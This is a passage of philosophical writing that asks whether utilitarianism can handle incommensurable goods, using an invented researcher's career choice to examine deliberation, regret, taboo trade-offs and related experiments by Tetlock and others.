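A more radical objection is that incommensurable goods rule out consequentialism altogether. People can't promote every good at once, and without a common measure they can't aim at the greatest amount of good either. On this view, a rational person may promote a good or respect it, but may not violate it. If Nadia takes the research post, she promotes knowledge. She no longer does as much as she could for her relationship with her father, but she can still respect it by visiting him and being honest with him. She would violate it if she deceived him for her own convenience.

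The first part of this argument assumes that a consequentialist must aim at the greatest amount of good. Sen's rule requires only that no available outcome is better than the one chosen, so Nadia can follow it even when there is no greatest amount. It also lets her devote herself to one good and give less to another, as the objector wants.

The two views disagree about violations. Suppose Nadia could take the research post and tell her father that the school had withdrawn its offer. He would never find out, and he would not think that she had chosen to leave. The outcome with the lie might be better under some admissible weights, because he would be happier, and worse under others, because their relationship would be less honest. Both outcomes would then be undominated, so a consequentialist would have to let her lie, but someone who thinks that lying to him violates their relationship would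 forbid it.

But the lack of a common measure does not explain why the lie is wrong. If his happiness and their honesty can't be measured against each other, then neither outcome is better, but we can't yet conclude which act is forbidden. The objector has to add that some ways of treating a good are wrong whatever their results. A person could accept or reject that claim whether or not goods share a common unit. So incommensurable goods are compatible with consequentialism unless we also accept this separate claim about respect, which consequentialists already reject.

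The objection is stronger when it targets how much Sen's rule allows. If no amount of research can be compared with any amount of a parent's well-being, the rule would allow Nadia to leave a father in desperate need for a slight advance in her work. A requirement to respect every good would set a limit. The utilitarian can also set one by rejecting any weights on which a slight advance in research counts for more than a father's desperate need. This requires comparing the two goods, but only very roughly.

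## Explaining why a permitted choice still feels hard

Suppose Nadia accepts that neither post is better and that she may take either. She could toss a coin. Most people in her place would keep thinking instead, and their friends would find that sensible. A utilitarian who says that either choice is right must explain what Nadia still has to think about.

Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, bases this puzzle on two observations about choices in which neither option is better. The first is that people regard either option as permissible. Someone who orders a takeaway can reasonably tell a nosy neighbour that cooking would have been healthier but ordering was more convenient. The second is that people keep deliberating when the choice is big. House hunters may decide that neither a small flat near work nor a bigger house further out is better, but they don't usually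 then roll a die. The observations are consistent, since one is about which acts are permissible and the other is about how people decide. But if both homes are acceptable, the extra deliberation seems pointless.

A shopper choosing among identical cans of beans doesn't worry like this, because the cans are equally good and she may take any of them. If the small-improvement argument is sound, Nadia's posts are not equally good, though she too may take either.

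Nadia's choice is also painful, but the pain does not solve Elson's puzzle. Tenenbaum calls a decision "affectively hard" if it is distressing to make, as when a patient agrees to lose an arm in a life-saving operation. It is "volitionally hard" if it takes great willpower, as it would if the surgeon had no proper anaesthetic. In both cases the patient can see at once what to do. A decision is "deliberatively hard" if it takes a lot of thought, as when a couple with complicated taxes must decide whether to file jointly. Elson's puzzle is why Nadia's choice is deliberatively hard.

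*Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, discusses Fredkin's paradox, in which the more evenly matched two options are, the harder it is to choose between them, although the choice matters less. The paradox fits choices between cans of beans or brands of toothpaste better than choices between careers, since a lot can depend on which of two unranked lives someone chooses.

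### Choosing among eligible options

In *Incommensurability and agency*, Raz (1999) contrasts two accounts of how people act. On the "rationalist" account, people typically do something because they think they have stronger reason to do it than to do anything else. On the "classical" account, which Raz prefers, they typically choose one of several "eligible" options, meaning options that their reasons allow. If five restaurants are better than all the others in town but not ranked against each other, a person can use reason to narrow the choice to those five, but has to pick one by an act of will.

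Raz thinks that most choices are like this. As Elson reconstructs his argument, only people's desires could rank nearly all of their options, and Raz denies that desires are reasons. A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences would disagree, but any utilitarian who accepts the weaker version of consequentialism can use Raz's account. Nadia would compare outcomes to rule out any post that is worse than another, and the choice among the rest would be up to her.

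It may then seem mysterious why Nadia takes research rather than teaching. Raz accepts that her reasons cannot fully explain this, and suggests that attachments that reason does not require are part of the explanation. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, denies that there is a gap in the explanation. If someone asks a friend why she drove into town, "to get a haircut" can be a complete answer, even if it doesn't explain why she didn't take the train. Similarly, Nadia could say that she took the research post to work on the problem that drew her into science. Bridges seems right that people accept such explanations, so a utilitarian need not worry that choosing between unranked posts would be unintelligible. But neither he nor Raz explains why Nadia should think for another week before she chooses.

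In *Hard Choices* (2017), Ruth Chang also objects to Raz's account of how desires enter the choice. In Raz's example, someone chooses between a pear and a banana that are incomparable, and he says that wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if the desire was relevant, the person should have counted it from the start, and the pear might then have been better. If it was not relevant, bringing it in later changes the question.

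Chang also distinguishes "picking" from "plumping". People pick when they choose arbitrarily between options they have enough reason to choose, such as equally good cans. They plump when their reasons support no conclusion, as she thinks happens when options are incomparable. Costella (2024), in *Hard choices and ultimate ends*, argues that picking is a legitimate way to make a hard choice but plumping is not. Chang thinks that in a choice between careers, either would usually be a mistake.

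### Making a reason by committing to something

In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang describes someone choosing between philosophy and a career as a trapeze artist. They have investigated both careers, imagined each in detail and taken advice, and have concluded that their reasons have run out, meaning they do not have most reason to choose either. It still seems appropriate to go on deliberating, and even to hope that this will reveal which career to choose.

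Someone who keeps deliberating might be checking for mistakes. Chang sets this possibility aside by supposing that the person is practically certain that their reasons have run out. Someone who is practically certain that they turned off the kitchen lights would be irrational to go home and check, even if they could conceivably be wrong. They would need to be much surer that they had not left a baby in a hot car, because the standard for practical certainty already takes the stakes into account. Chang adds that when a person is practically certain that their reasons have run out in a choice between two dinners, further deliberation would be silly. She denies that the importance of a career explains the difference between the two choices, since importance cannot restore reasons that have run out.

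In her explanation, deliberation has two stages. People first consider their "given" reasons, which come from facts about the options or from their own desires. If these don't settle the choice, people can create "will-based" reasons by committing themselves to something about one option. A person who would secretly enjoy wearing sequins could make that previously irrelevant fact a reason to join the circus. Nadia could commit herself to her research problem, or to being part of her father's ordinary week, and then have most reason to take the post that went with it. The Oxford blog post applies the idea to disputes about a sick child's treatment, where people may commit themselves to caring more about, say, relieving suffering than about the rights of parents.

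A person can also will something to be a reason when it already was one, such as the thrill of performing. This may look like the double counting that Chang finds in Raz. She answers that one fact can provide two reasons if the reasons have different sources, just as one apple can exert both gravitational and electromagnetic force on another object. But that answer helps only if willing can be a source of reasons, which her critics doubt.

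Chang limits this power to choices that the given reasons do not settle. A gangster therefore cannot acquire a reason to murder his enemies by willing one. Chang does not require anyone to use the power. Nadia might "drift" into teaching because it was the easiest course or would please her father, without committing to either consideration. Chang says that many law students have drifted into law school. Committing, by contrast, partly determines who a person is, which is why people usually commit to careers and not to dinners, although a great chef might commit to both.

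Elson sets out Chang's argument from continued deliberation in five steps, and notes that she means it to be suggestive rather than conclusive:

1. Sometimes people's reasons run out.
2. When this happens, they often keep deliberating.
3. They often consider this rational, although they would not if one option were better or the two were equally good.
4. The best explanation is that deliberating about unranked options is not a waste of time.
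5. The best explanation of that is that people create reasons by deliberating.

Elson rejects the third step. He argues that it can be rational to keep deliberating when one option is better, and irrational when neither is. Suppose one bunch of bananas is slightly less bruised and another is slightly bigger, and neither is better overall. Nobody should weigh them and take notes to decide between them. He grants that it would be perverse to keep deliberating between options known to be exactly equal, but thinks options are hardly ever like this unless they are identical, as cans of beans are. If he is right, whether to keep thinking depends on how much time and effort it would take and what it would achieve, rather than on whether the options are unranked.

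### What another week of thought is worth

Elson needed travel insurance for a trip to Texas. After a reasonable search, he found the cheapest policy that met his standards and believed it was the best. He kept searching anyway, and wondered whether his standards were right. He eventually bought the policy he had already found. The extra search had made him more confident that he was not wasting money, and he thinks this reassurance was valuable in itself.

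He also compares bananas with avocados. At his local discount shop he takes bananas after a quick look, because seriously damaged ones are rare, but he inspects each avocado. The stakes are only slightly higher with avocados. He inspects them mainly because they are more likely to be bad, so a careful look is more likely to help.

We can do the same calculation for Nadia. Suppose both employers would give her an extra week, and that the worry and inconvenience of waiting would reduce the total by half a point, counting everyone involved. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she could use the week to arrange to do the research from a laboratory near her father. That job would score 90 for work, 90 for family and friends and 70 for income, which gives a total of 87 on either set of weights. This is about 20 points more than the better of her two posts (21 more on the work-first weights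 and 19 more on the family-first weights). The expected gain from waiting is therefore 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. Subtracting the half point for worry and inconvenience leaves an average gain of 1.5 points, so she should take the week.

The week would be worth taking as long as the chance of finding something was above 2.5 per cent. If that chance halved each week because she tried the most promising ideas first, a second week would still bring an expected gain of 1 point against a loss of half a point, and a third would only break even. Even in the first week, she would find nothing nine times out of ten. People who think for another week and then choose between the same two posts have therefore not necessarily wasted the week.

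A utilitarian has even more reason to investigate the effects on other people. Suppose Nadia thinks her research is equally likely to raise the chance of a treatment by one percentage point or by a tenth of a point. On the work-first weights, research scores 27 points higher than teaching in the first case and 18 points lower in the second. If she had to choose now, she would take research, which is 4.5 points better on average. If she could first find out which case was real, she would avoid an 18-point mistake half the time, so the information would be worth 9 points. On the family-first weights, it would be worth 8.5. Asking the research group who else it might hire could therefore be a much better use of her time than comparing Sunday lunches with experiments again.

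Chang could accept all this and reply that Nadia is not yet practically certain that her reasons have run out. Elson answers that deliberation can be useful even to someone who is certain. He imagines a prisoner who has an hour to wait before escaping and is sure that hitting the guard with a flowerpot will be better than locking him in the bathroom. The prisoner can sensibly spend the hour reviewing the plan and what might go wrong. But this example shows only that a person may keep thinking after making up their mind, and Nadia is still undecided.

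### Choosing for the right reasons

Tenenbaum argues that people are often required to deliberate about unranked options, not just allowed to. In Tenenbaum's example, Mary, a professor, has advised many colleagues on whether to retire early. After hearing the details, she has always concluded that neither choice was better. When her own turn comes, she has no reason to think she is different, so she is practically certain that her options are unranked too. It would still be bizarre for her to choose without any thought, and just as odd for her colleague Larry to choose as soon as she told him that neither of his options was better.

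He also points to what people think about when they deliberate. An investor who is almost sure that bonds are a better investment than bitcoin, but keeps deliberating, will tend to check the calculations for errors and ask whether the sources were reliable. Mary would think about her grandchild, her students and her savings, just as she would if she had no idea how her options compared.

Tenenbaum thinks that existing theories cannot explain why a permitted choice still feels hard. If Mary's options are roughly equal, or if it is vague which is better, she already knows that she may choose either. Chang at least gives her something further to do, which is to commit herself to one option, but Tenenbaum doubts that this is deliberation. If the reasons Mary already had favored committing herself to retirement over work, her options would not have been on a par. If she had to create the reasons,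 she would first have to decide which ones to create. So she could not settle what to commit to by weighing reasons, although that is what she seems to be doing.

His own explanation starts from an idea he finds in Kant, that acting rationally means making the right choice for the right reasons. He illustrates it with a menu on which asparagus soup is tasty and healthy, a cheese soufflé is tastier but unhealthy, and raw broccoli is healthier but not tasty. Someone may choose the soup to eat something both tasty and healthy. But someone who cares only about taste should have the soufflé, and someone who cares only about health, the broccoli. Whether the soup is a good choice therefore depends on why the person chooses it.

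Mary knows that there is some good way of choosing to retire, but not whether her own way is good. Suppose she retires so that she can move to Minnesota, where her family lives, and still have enough money. She could have moved there and kept her job, with just as much time for her family and more money, but she does not know this because she deleted the administration's emails unread. So her reason for retiring was bad. If she had retired to write a novel, her reason might have been good, since the job would have left her too little time to write. She can always make her plans more specific and check them again, so she has no obvious place to stop.

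This explains much of what Nadia does. She can know that she is permitted to take the research post without knowing whether to take it for the problem, the prestige or the city, or how she would then live. The condition also explains why she should take the better-paid of two gambles when she can't tell which post either would bring. Because she has no idea which gamble leads to teaching, she can't turn down the extra money for the sake of being near her father.

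A utilitarian can use much of this explanation without accepting the condition itself. Mary's mistake about Minnesota matters because it costs her money and gains her nothing. We can describe the mistake by listing her options in more detail, so that "retire and move" is worse than "keep the job and move". Tenenbaum anticipates this reply and objects that the list would quickly become unmanageable, so Mary would have to rely on rules of thumb. That objection is weak against a utilitarian who already expects people to rely on them. Rules such as "read the employer's policy first" and "imagine an ordinary week" would lead Mary to think about the same things Tenenbaum wants her to think about.

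The utilitarian cannot agree with Tenenbaum about the soup, however. It tastes the same and is just as healthy whatever the reason for ordering it, so by a utilitarian criterion the reason cannot make the choice wrong. Tenenbaum also imagines Jeri, who lets a very reliable planner decide where to live, whom to marry and when to divorce, and hardly ever learns why. He thinks something is seriously wrong with this life and that no amount of success could make up for it. A utilitarian can count understanding one's own choices as part of well-being, but must then admit that enough of other goods could outweigh it. People who share Tenenbaum's reaction to Jeri will find this unsatisfying.

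Some of the difficulty may come from being unable to do justice to two different goods at once, which ranking the options does not change. Tenenbaum credits the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou with a compelling argument that choices can be hard in this way even when one option is better. If Nadia's father needed daily care, she would know that she should go home, but she still could not do justice to her research. Whether or not he needs that care, she may be able to do more justice to both goods over time, for example by taking the research post for five years and then moving back. Working out whether such a plan is possible takes thought, and a utilitarian can explain why it is worth the effort.

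### When Nadia knows all the facts

Suppose that someone completely reliable tells Nadia exactly how each life would go for her and everyone else, and that no third job or clever plan is available. The totals are still unranked because different admissible weights give different rankings. She can't find a better option by waiting, so each extra week loses her half a point and gains her at most some reassurance. On the calculation above, she should choose at once, but she might well be unable to decide.

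Elson, who thinks unranked options are cases of vagueness, suggests that what looks like deliberation may be puzzlement. Suppose someone has to choose the shortest tall man in a crowded room, and each extra millimetre of height costs them £1. They would probably walk up and down for a while, even though they couldn't do better than picking one of the borderline men. We wouldn't call them irrational for lingering. A utilitarian can accept this explanation, but it doesn't describe Nadia's thoughts very well, since she is thinking about her father's evenings and her experiments rather than where to draw a line.

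Nadia might also settle the matter by changing what she wants. Wang, in *An internalist approach to hard choices*, suggests that a choice is hard when a person regards several ways of combining their desires as permissible, and that they resolve it by adjusting the strength of those desires. Elson similarly allows a person in Nadia's position to visit a therapist who would strengthen one desire, or the therapist's colleague, who would strengthen the other. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, strengthening a desire could make one post better for her. A utilitarian who thinks well-being consists in pleasure or several basic goods would need to know whether the stronger desire would also make her happier or improve her work and relationships.

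Commitment can have such effects. Suppose that committing fully would add 10 points to whichever life Nadia chose, because she would work harder at it and wonder less about the other.

| | Total, work-first weights | Total, family-first weights |
|---|---|---|
| A, half-hearted | 66 | 60 |
| A, committed | 76 | 70 |
| B, half-hearted | 64 | 68 |
| B, committed | 74 | 78 |

If Nadia has committed herself to research and could take up teaching only half-heartedly, research is better on both sets of weights. The utilitarian can therefore agree with Chang that a commitment can give Nadia most reason to choose one post. Chang explains this by saying that willing is itself a source of reasons, while the utilitarian says that the commitment improves the outcome. For the utilitarian, Nadia also has a reason to commit herself rather than drift, because each committed life is better than its half-hearted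 version.

But the two committed lives are still unranked, so the table does not show her which commitment to make. A utilitarian could suggest that she toss a coin and commit to the result. Many people could not do this, because they can commit fully only to something they have thought about and chosen on its merits. If she is one of them, thinking about her father's evenings and her experiments is still useful, because it helps her form a lasting attachment.

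This is probably the best explanation a utilitarian can give of why Nadia keeps thinking when she has nothing left to find out, but it implies that her thinking is useful for a reason she does not have in mind. Suppose a harmless pill would make her just as devoted to whichever post the coin selected. The utilitarian would have no objection to the pill, unless there is some value in Nadia making up her own mind. Nadia would probably refuse it, because she is trying to decide which of the two lives to care about more, and the pill would stop her from asking that question without helping her answer it.

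## Explaining loss, regret and the refusal to trade

Suppose Nadia takes the research post, commits herself to it and never thinks she chose wrongly. On Sundays she still misses her father's kitchen, and a good week in the laboratory does not make up for it. On the work-first weights, research scores 66 points and teaching 64, so she is 2 points better off. If these scores describe her choice correctly, it is hard to see why she should feel this way.

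Bernard Williams, in "Conflicts of Values" (1979), and Michael Stocker, in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), used this kind of feeling to argue that goods are not all amounts of one thing. If they were, someone who took the larger amount would have everything the smaller amount offered and more, so they would have lost nothing and have nothing to regret. But people who choose rightly can sensibly regret what they gave up, so goods must differ in kind.

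Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, illustrates the argument with two choices. Someone who picks a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one would be silly to regret the medium one. Someone who lies on a beach instead of discussing philosophy may have the better day and still regret the understanding they missed. Some philosophers reply that this person only regrets not being able to do both. Heathwood points out that a person might also wish they could have both milkshakes, but nobody confuses that wish with regret for the medium one.

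A utilitarian who counts research and closeness as separate components of well-being can say that Nadia has lost some closeness. But the same argument applies to well-being itself. If both components matter only for how much well-being they add, she has turned down 64 points of well-being for 66, and that seems like choosing the larger of two milkshakes.

### Regretting a smaller amount of the same good

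According to Hurka (1996), regret requires only that the greater good does not include the lesser one, so the two goods can be of the same kind. Hooker (1996), commenting on Hurka's argument, considers someone who can give a friend either one pleasure or that same pleasure plus another. Anyone who gives both has nothing to regret, because the friend has not missed anything. But suppose the choice is between 5 units of pleasure for Ann and 10 for Bob. If Bob gets his 10, Ann goes without, and it makes sense to regret that even if pleasure is the only good.

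Hurka bases this on the general view that people should care about each good in proportion to how good it is. Nadia had reason to want both lives before she chose. Choosing one did not make the other less good, so she still has reason to wish she could have had it, although she should be more pleased about the life she has.

Her scores show when regret makes sense. If she takes A+ instead of A, she gets everything in A plus £500, so she has nothing to regret. The research post does not include everything the teaching post offers. On the work-first weights, choosing it gains her 20 points from work and 3 from income but loses her 21 from family and friends, a net gain of 2. She would also gain 2 points by choosing the research post over the same post with about £670 less pay, but she would give up nothing. The difference between two totals is therefore a poor guide to how much a person will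 miss.

Stocker (1996) agrees that people can rationally regret Ann's loss, but only because each person matters separately, and he thinks that this already makes the theory pluralist. He gives the example of a parent who has to spend most of their free time with a sick child and regrets having so little left for the child's brother. But he cannot see how he could rationally regret watching *Fargo* at one cinema instead of another if the pleasure would have been exactly the same. Hurka replies that a theory has only one value if it explains the goodness of all good things in the same way. A hedonist can say that Ann's pleasure and Bob's are both good because they are pleasures.

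This is partly a dispute about how to count values, which a utilitarian does not have to settle. Stocker allows that goods of different kinds may be comparable. His more direct challenge is that a theory counting only total pleasure, no matter whose it is, cannot allow for rational regret once someone has chosen the better act.

McIntyre (1996) raises a further problem about pleasures within one life. Someone may get more pleasure from a novel by Edith Wharton than they would have got from her short stories, and still miss the pleasure of finishing a story in one sitting. A hedonist can say that this pleasure has a different character, but McIntyre asks why anyone would miss that character if only the amount of pleasure matters. Hurka answers that a person can wish for a good they didn't get without thinking it was better than the one they got. That may make some regret rational. But a utilitarian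 with a list of basic goods can explain Nadia's regret more simply, because closeness to her father is on the list and she has less of it.

Her regret is not evidence that the posts are unranked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Griffin argues that when one good can't replace another, people often mistakenly conclude that the two can't be compared. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still feel that the vanilla doesn't replace the chocolate.

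### Caring about each person separately

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Value Receptacles* gives a utilitarian answer to the challenge about totals. He imagines Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save only one of two poisoned people. The total will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks Connie makes a serious moral mistake by treating the two people as fungible.

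Chappell traces the mistake to what he calls "token-monistic utilitarianism", the view that only one particular thing, total well-being, is good in itself. Each person's well-being then matters only as a part of the total. His alternative is "token-pluralistic utilitarianism", the view that each person's well-being is a separate good, though all these goods are of the same kind. Someone whose attitudes fitted this theory would have a separate desire for each person's well-being. In Connie's place, they could save either person, but they would feel torn and would regret the other's death for that person's sake. He therefore says that an even trade between people calls for ambivalence rather than indifference.

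On this view, a gain to one person can outweigh a loss to another without cancelling it. If someone has to invest $5 to earn $10, they have no reason to regret the $5, because they care only about how much money they have. But people can regret other losses even when they are right to accept them. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) describes an art lover who would smother a fire with one painting to save five others, but would still regret losing it.

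Ambivalence does not require options to be unranked. Chappell says a person might be torn between two exactly equal goods even though the slightest inducement would settle the choice. The small-improvement test therefore cannot show whether someone treats two goods as fungible.

The theory fits Nadia's feelings about other people well. If her research would raise the chance of a treatment by one percentage point, research has the higher total, 52 points to 25. Her father still misses out on the 15 points he would have gained if she had come home, and the patients' expected gain of 50 does not make his evenings less lonely. She can think she chose rightly and still be sorry for his sake. She does not know who the patients will be, so she cannot have a separate desire for each of them. Chappell accepts a general concern for such people as a placeholder for the desires she would have if she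 knew who they were.

Seth Lazar objected that nobody could value total well-being for itself and each person's well-being only as a means, since the total is just everyone's well-being taken together. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, replies that people do have this attitude to some goods. Someone choosing between equally pleasant massages of the left and right foot may not care which they get, because they want that kind of pleasure, not the pleasure of a particular foot.

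A reader of Chappell's earlier blog post, *The Separateness of Persons* (2012), complained that the distinction is empty if both versions of utilitarianism always recommend the same acts. Chappell replied that we can ask which attitudes would be fitting if the theory were true, as well as which would have good effects. Token-pluralistic utilitarianism adds nothing to the usual criterion for judging Nadia's choice, but it helps the model fit her experience by explaining why she can be sorry about a choice she would make again.

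### Different goods within one life

Chappell's theory does not yet explain why Nadia should feel torn between her own work and friendships. If her well-being is a single good, both are parts of it, as two $10 bills are parts of $20. She should then be indifferent to an even trade between them. Chappell treats similar pleasures as fungible but a great painting and an equally great sculpture as separate goods. He suggests that people may find, on reflection, that they treat their own interests at different times as fungible, but he does not take a side.

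A utilitarian could extend the theory by treating the components of a person's well-being as separate goods too. Nadia would then want both success in her research and closeness to her father, and neither merely as a way to increase her well-being. This extension is easiest for a utilitarian who thinks well-being consists of a list of basic goods. A hedonist could follow Hurka and treat pleasures that feel different as separate goods, but would have to answer McIntyre.

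The extension needs a limit, or every lunch would be irreplaceable. If Nadia's father cancelled lunch one Sunday and they had an equally good one on Tuesday, she would probably feel that she had lost nothing. She would feel differently if hours in the laboratory replaced all their lunches, however valuable those hours were, or if an equally pleasant companion replaced her father. So she treats their lunches as fungible with each other, but not closeness with research, or her father with anyone else.

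A critic who says that this merely copies Nadia's feelings into the theory is partly right, since the utilitarian criterion does not require her to have separate desires. But the extension commits the utilitarian to a claim that could be false. Chappell thinks each desire should be as strong as its object is valuable. If closeness matters to Nadia in a way that no amount of research could outweigh, separate desires of this kind will not describe how she feels.

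### Offers that people refuse to consider

Suppose that Nadia has taken the teaching post, and a billionaire offers her £20,000 a year to see her father and friends no more than she would have from the distant city. If extra money keeps its value, £20,000 is worth 60 points on her scales. She would lose 21 points from family and friends on the work-first weights or 27 on the family-first weights, and her father would lose 15. The total would rise by at least 18 points, but the offer would probably insult Nadia.

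Raz discusses a similar offer of money to leave one's spouse for a month. People are typically indignant at such offers, yet many move away from people they love for a better-paid job and see nothing wrong in it. Raz explains the difference by what the two acts symbolise. Someone who moves for a job is balancing companionship against other parts of life, which people may do in different ways, whereas someone who accepts the offer treats companionship as if it were for sale.

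Raz then argues that people's refusal expresses a high regard for companionship only if they believe that companionship and money are incomparable. A high regard rules out believing that companionship is worth less than money or exactly as much. If they believed that it was worth more, he argues, they should be willing to buy it, and they aren't. He concludes that nobody can be a friend or a spouse without believing that the two are incomparable. Philosophers call this "constitutive incommensurability", because the belief is part of what makes the relationship what it is. On this view, people who prefer money to friends make no mistake, so long as they realise that they cannot have friends.

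Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, doubts that friendship depends on believing that friendship and money are incomparable. People who think a friendship is worth more than a dollar can still be friends. Many people have never considered whether the two are comparable, and deciding that they are would not show that these people had never had a friend. Incomparability is also symmetrical between friendship and money, so it is hard to see how believing in it could express a high regard for friendship in particular. Chang suspects that Raz's argument is appealing because "incomparable" can also mean far better than the rest, as in "an incomparable performance".

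People's refusal to buy friends does not show much either, because nobody can buy a relationship as they would buy a car. Chang imagines a lonely rich person who could give God a yacht in return for a shared past with a friend. Such a person would, and should, be willing to make the trade.

A simple ranking can also explain why people refuse to trade friendship for money or money for friendship. They may think it best to avoid a direct exchange, second best to have the friendship and third best to have the money. Raz mentions this ranking and admits that it fits people's choices, but he denies that it represents how they value these things.

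An indirect utilitarian, who separates what makes an act right from how people should decide, can recommend living by this ranking. If Nadia considered every offer for her time with her father, he could not rely on her, and she might talk herself into accepting a bad one. They are both better off if she refuses such offers without weighing them. She can still consider a distant job, because people need to be able to balance the parts of their lives.

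This explains why her indignation is useful, but Nadia thinks the offer deserves it. The utilitarian can add that the scores left something out. If Nadia took the money, her father might learn that she had sold their Sundays, and what remained of their relationship would be worth less than the calculation assumed. Both answers allow that some price might be high enough. That seems right in some cases. Chang notes that a million dollars could pay for an operation to save one's mother, and Nadia's father might well want her to accept the billionaire's money for that. But if the money would only buy luxuries, a utilitarian has to say that enough of them would justify the sale, and many people would disagree.

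### Comparisons that have no point

Elizabeth Anderson defends constitutive incommensurability differently, by arguing that some comparisons are pointless. Her argument rests on her view that for something to be valuable is just for it to be rational to have a favourable attitude towards it, such as love, respect or awe. In her example of the dying mother and the friend, the two goods play different parts in deliberation. She also thinks that ranking every work of art would be pointless and dull, and that on a free Sunday afternoon it makes sense to leave room for whims and moods.

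Chang replies that almost any comparison could be useful to someone. A judge would need to compare doggerel with subway graffiti if both were entered in a competition for young artists, even though nobody ordinarily needs to. People may choose a dessert on a whim and still have a reason to compare how nutritious the desserts are. Goods that play different parts in deliberation may also be comparable, since comparable goods need not share a valuable feature.

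On an ordinary Sunday, Nadia has no reason to ask what lunch with her father is worth in pounds, and she might be offended if somebody else asked. She would have a reason if the research post paid £10,000 more than the teaching post. It is hard to believe that the comparison had no answer until the employer offered her more money. Anderson's argument is therefore better at explaining why people dislike such questions than at showing that they have no answer.

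### Experiments on forbidden trades

Psychologists call an exchange a "taboo trade-off" if it sets something people regard as sacred against something ordinary, usually money. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, report that people asked to put a price on their children or on acts of friendship find the question morally offensive, not just confusing or hard to answer.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) tested such reactions. Between 1991 and 1994, the researchers recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 of them as clear libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food, a house and medical care, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body parts, adoption rights and a substitute to serve one's prison sentence. The researchers combined the students' anger,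 their opinion of anyone who would permit the trade and their wish to shun or punish such people into an outrage score from 1 to 7. Taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and ordinary ones 2.68. The 12 libertarians expressed little outrage at either.

The researchers also asked the students how willing they would be to help campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals who had just judged the taboo purchases averaged 5.68 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for liberals who answered this question first. Conservatives averaged 5.46 and 4.48 respectively. Perhaps merely thinking about such trades made the students feel tainted, so they wanted to reaffirm their values. But as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, the list of purchases may simply have made the threat seem more real.

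In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In one version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the other, Robert had only one liver and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. The researchers call this a "tragic trade-off", because both sides are sacred. They also varied whether Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it hard and took a long time, and which option he chose. The average outrage, again out of 7, was:

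| | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the hospital's other needs | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or the other child | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People therefore thought worse of Robert when he hesitated over money but better of him when he hesitated over a second child. They were least outraged when he quickly chose Johnny over the hospital's other needs (1.51) and most outraged when he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital (5.71).

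Tetlock and colleagues connect these reactions with Raz's theory. They define a sacred value as one that a community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. But something infinitely important can still be compared with other things. If Johnny's life is infinitely more important than money, it is better than any amount of money. The results fit infinite importance more easily than incomparability. If participants had thought neither option was better, it is unclear why they would have approved of a quick decision for Johnny and condemned the opposite one. They would probably have reacted much the same way if they thought his life was worth a great deal more than $1 million, but not infinitely more.

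The results also do not show that the participants were right. Better equipment and doctors save lives, but the story leaves out how many. If the money would have saved three other children, Robert was really choosing between Johnny and them. According to Tetlock (2003), people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. A utilitarian may say that the new description helps them see what is at stake, although it could equally make a bad trade sound respectable.

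Outrage also doesn't reliably predict what people would do themselves. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people may say a value is infinitely important and then choose as if it were not. A parent whom an offer of money for a child's safety would disgust may still buy a less safe car because it is cheaper.

Nadia's choice is more like the one between the two children than the one between Johnny and the budget, though far less is at stake. Her father might be touched to learn that she had spent two weeks deciding between him and her research, but he would be hurt if the alternative had been the billionaire's £20,000.

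## Checking the model against how people choose

Nadia is invented, so her choice can't show how real people choose. Experiments can help, because a person who ranks options by a total should choose in predictable ways. If Nadia had one fixed set of weights, she would rank the two posts the same way however we asked, and a third, worse offer would not change her ranking. If she had several admissible sets, she might take research one day and teaching the next, but she would never take A when she could have A+.

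Experiments can also show whether people can make the judgments that a method such as weighted scoring requires. They provide only indirect evidence about the criterion of rightness, which would be doubtful only if there were nothing to add up. A utilitarian who thinks well-being consists in satisfied preferences needs people to have fairly settled preferences, but one who counts pleasure or basic goods does not. Most of the experiments below concern what people choose for themselves, so they test how people compare goods within one life, not whether people count everyone equally.

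### The case against a common currency

The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that people have no general scale of value on which they compare everything they choose between. They accept that this is hard to prove directly, so they collect findings that would be puzzling if people had such a scale and unsurprising if they didn't.

In Walasek and Brown's main example, a university must appoint one of two candidates. The first has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and an average teaching score of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The university should appoint the first if only research matters and the second if only teaching matters. But if both matter, the selectors have to decide whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. Walasek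 and Brown think this question has no answer, because no wider covering value, such as academic quality, includes both. This is a much stronger claim than saying that research and teaching share no unit.

Walasek and Brown do allow trade-offs within a single covering value, such as teaching. Suppose that a one-standard-deviation increase in extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, while the same increase in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. Selectors who care only about teaching can trade one trait against the other. Selecting only for research requires different weights for the same traits, and Walasek and Brown see no way to combine the two sets of weights.

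They sort choices into four types:

- *No covering value applies.* People can only choose at random. This is rare, since even chalk and cheese can be compared as paperweights.
- *Only one covering value applies.* The choice is straightforward, but this is rare too, because most things differ in several respects.
- *Several apply, but only one matters at the time.* A thirsty person takes a sorbet and a hungry one takes fries. Someone who switches between them during the day has not been inconsistent.
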